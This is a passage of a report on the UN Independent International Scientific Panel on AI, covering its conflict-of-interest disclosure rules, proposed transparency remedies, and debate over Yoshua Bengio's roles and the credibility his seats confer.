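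The panel needs donors because the General Assembly told the UN to support it "within existing resources". Governments wrote disclosure duties into the founding resolution and toughened one of them during the negotiations. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The General Assembly's final version requires disclosure, both at nomination and afterwards, but it drops the explicit mention of potential and perceived conflicts and doesn't require anyone to publish what members declare. Donations must be "made public", and the panel may think it has done this by naming the donors.

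Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Most conflicts of interest don't involve instructions, so the promise doesn't cover them.

The table compares these arrangements with three that Tucker and colleagues describe.

| Body | What happens to members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | It publishes each member's disclosure form in a searchable database |
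| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews individual disclosures in confidence |
| UN scientific panel | Members must disclose conflicts, but it had published no declarations by July 2026 |

The Umeå researchers want the UN panel to follow the medicines agency. One objection is that the agency assesses drugs that companies hope to sell, so an expert's shares can matter directly, while the UN panel approves nothing. The IPCC's work is more similar, and it keeps its forms confidential. But governments go through the IPCC's summaries line by line, while nobody outside the UN panel has to approve its text, so its readers have more reason to want to know who wrote it.

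Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies. Three are for the panel itself:

- publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements
- publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert comments
- present competing views openly, with wording that shows how strong the evidence is for each

The other two proposals depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. The first is to publish members' interests and the size and conditions of donations, and to set up a permanent conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. The second is to pool donations, so that no country's money pays for a particular document, and to separate the panel's scientific work from Amandeep Singh Gill's office, which has policy aims of its own.

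Publishing declarations would probably reveal little about Bengio, because journalists have already named LawZero's main donors, but outsiders would learn far more about the other 39 members. Meeting records would do more to settle the argument about Bengio, since they could show whether he proposed the passages on loss of control and who resisted them. Recusal is the hardest remedy to apply to him, because the panel would lose its best-known specialist on loss of control if he had to step aside whenever LawZero might benefit. The panel could instead let another member lead the drafting and present the findings.

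The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have excluded at least the seven panel members whose main employers are companies, but not necessarily a professor whose non-profit has wealthy donors. The European Union (2025) adopted rules under which experts on its own AI scientific panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems. Bengio also sits on that panel, according to Kahl.

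### Which way credibility flows

Bengio was well known before he joined the panels, and journalists and politicians still cite his earlier reputation when they introduce him. When the UN announced the panel's members, CTV News called him an "artificial intelligence pioneer". In the House of Lords debate *AI Systems* in January 2026, Clement-Jones (2026), who had himself signed the call for red lines, used almost the same words and mentioned Bengio's Turing Award. These examples suggest that Bengio adds more to the panels' standing than they add to his.

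The seats do give advocates a more authoritative source to cite, though. On the day the 2026 Safety Report came out, Lord Tarassenko cited it during a Lords debate on superintelligence. He introduced it as the work of 100 experts from 30 countries, chaired by one of the "so-called godfathers of AI" (Hansard, 2026). With a report like that, an advocate doesn't have to rely on one scientist's opinion. The institutions around Bengio also benefit. Mila presents its part in the UN report as "a concrete illustration" of its scientific rigour, and a UK parliamentary committee invited LawZero's senior director of research and development to give evidence.

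It is difficult to prove that the seats caused any of this. A Turing Award winner's new laboratory would have attracted invitations anyway, and LawZero raised its first $30 million before the UN panel had any members, though Bengio had by then been chairing the Safety Report for a year and a half. Kahl mentions the "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of recognition to attract more recognition. When Britain appointed Bengio to chair the Safety Report, it listed his membership of a UN advisory board among his credentials. The results would look the same whether several institutions had judged him independently or each had relied on the judgement of the one before.

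Evidence that his advocacy has lowered trust in the reports comes mainly from commentators such as Salvaggio and the Umeå researchers, who saw prominent members' work reflected in the UN panel's language or priorities. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials or the public trust the reports less because of who chairs them.

Governments that complained about the UN panel gave other reasons. Ukraine objected to a Russian banker. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Britain, which had itself appointed Bengio to the Safety Report, called trust in the panel's independence one of the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints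 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. If the UN published how it had chosen the 40 members and what interests they had declared, it would address part of the American complaint and most of what the Umeå researchers asked for on members' interests.
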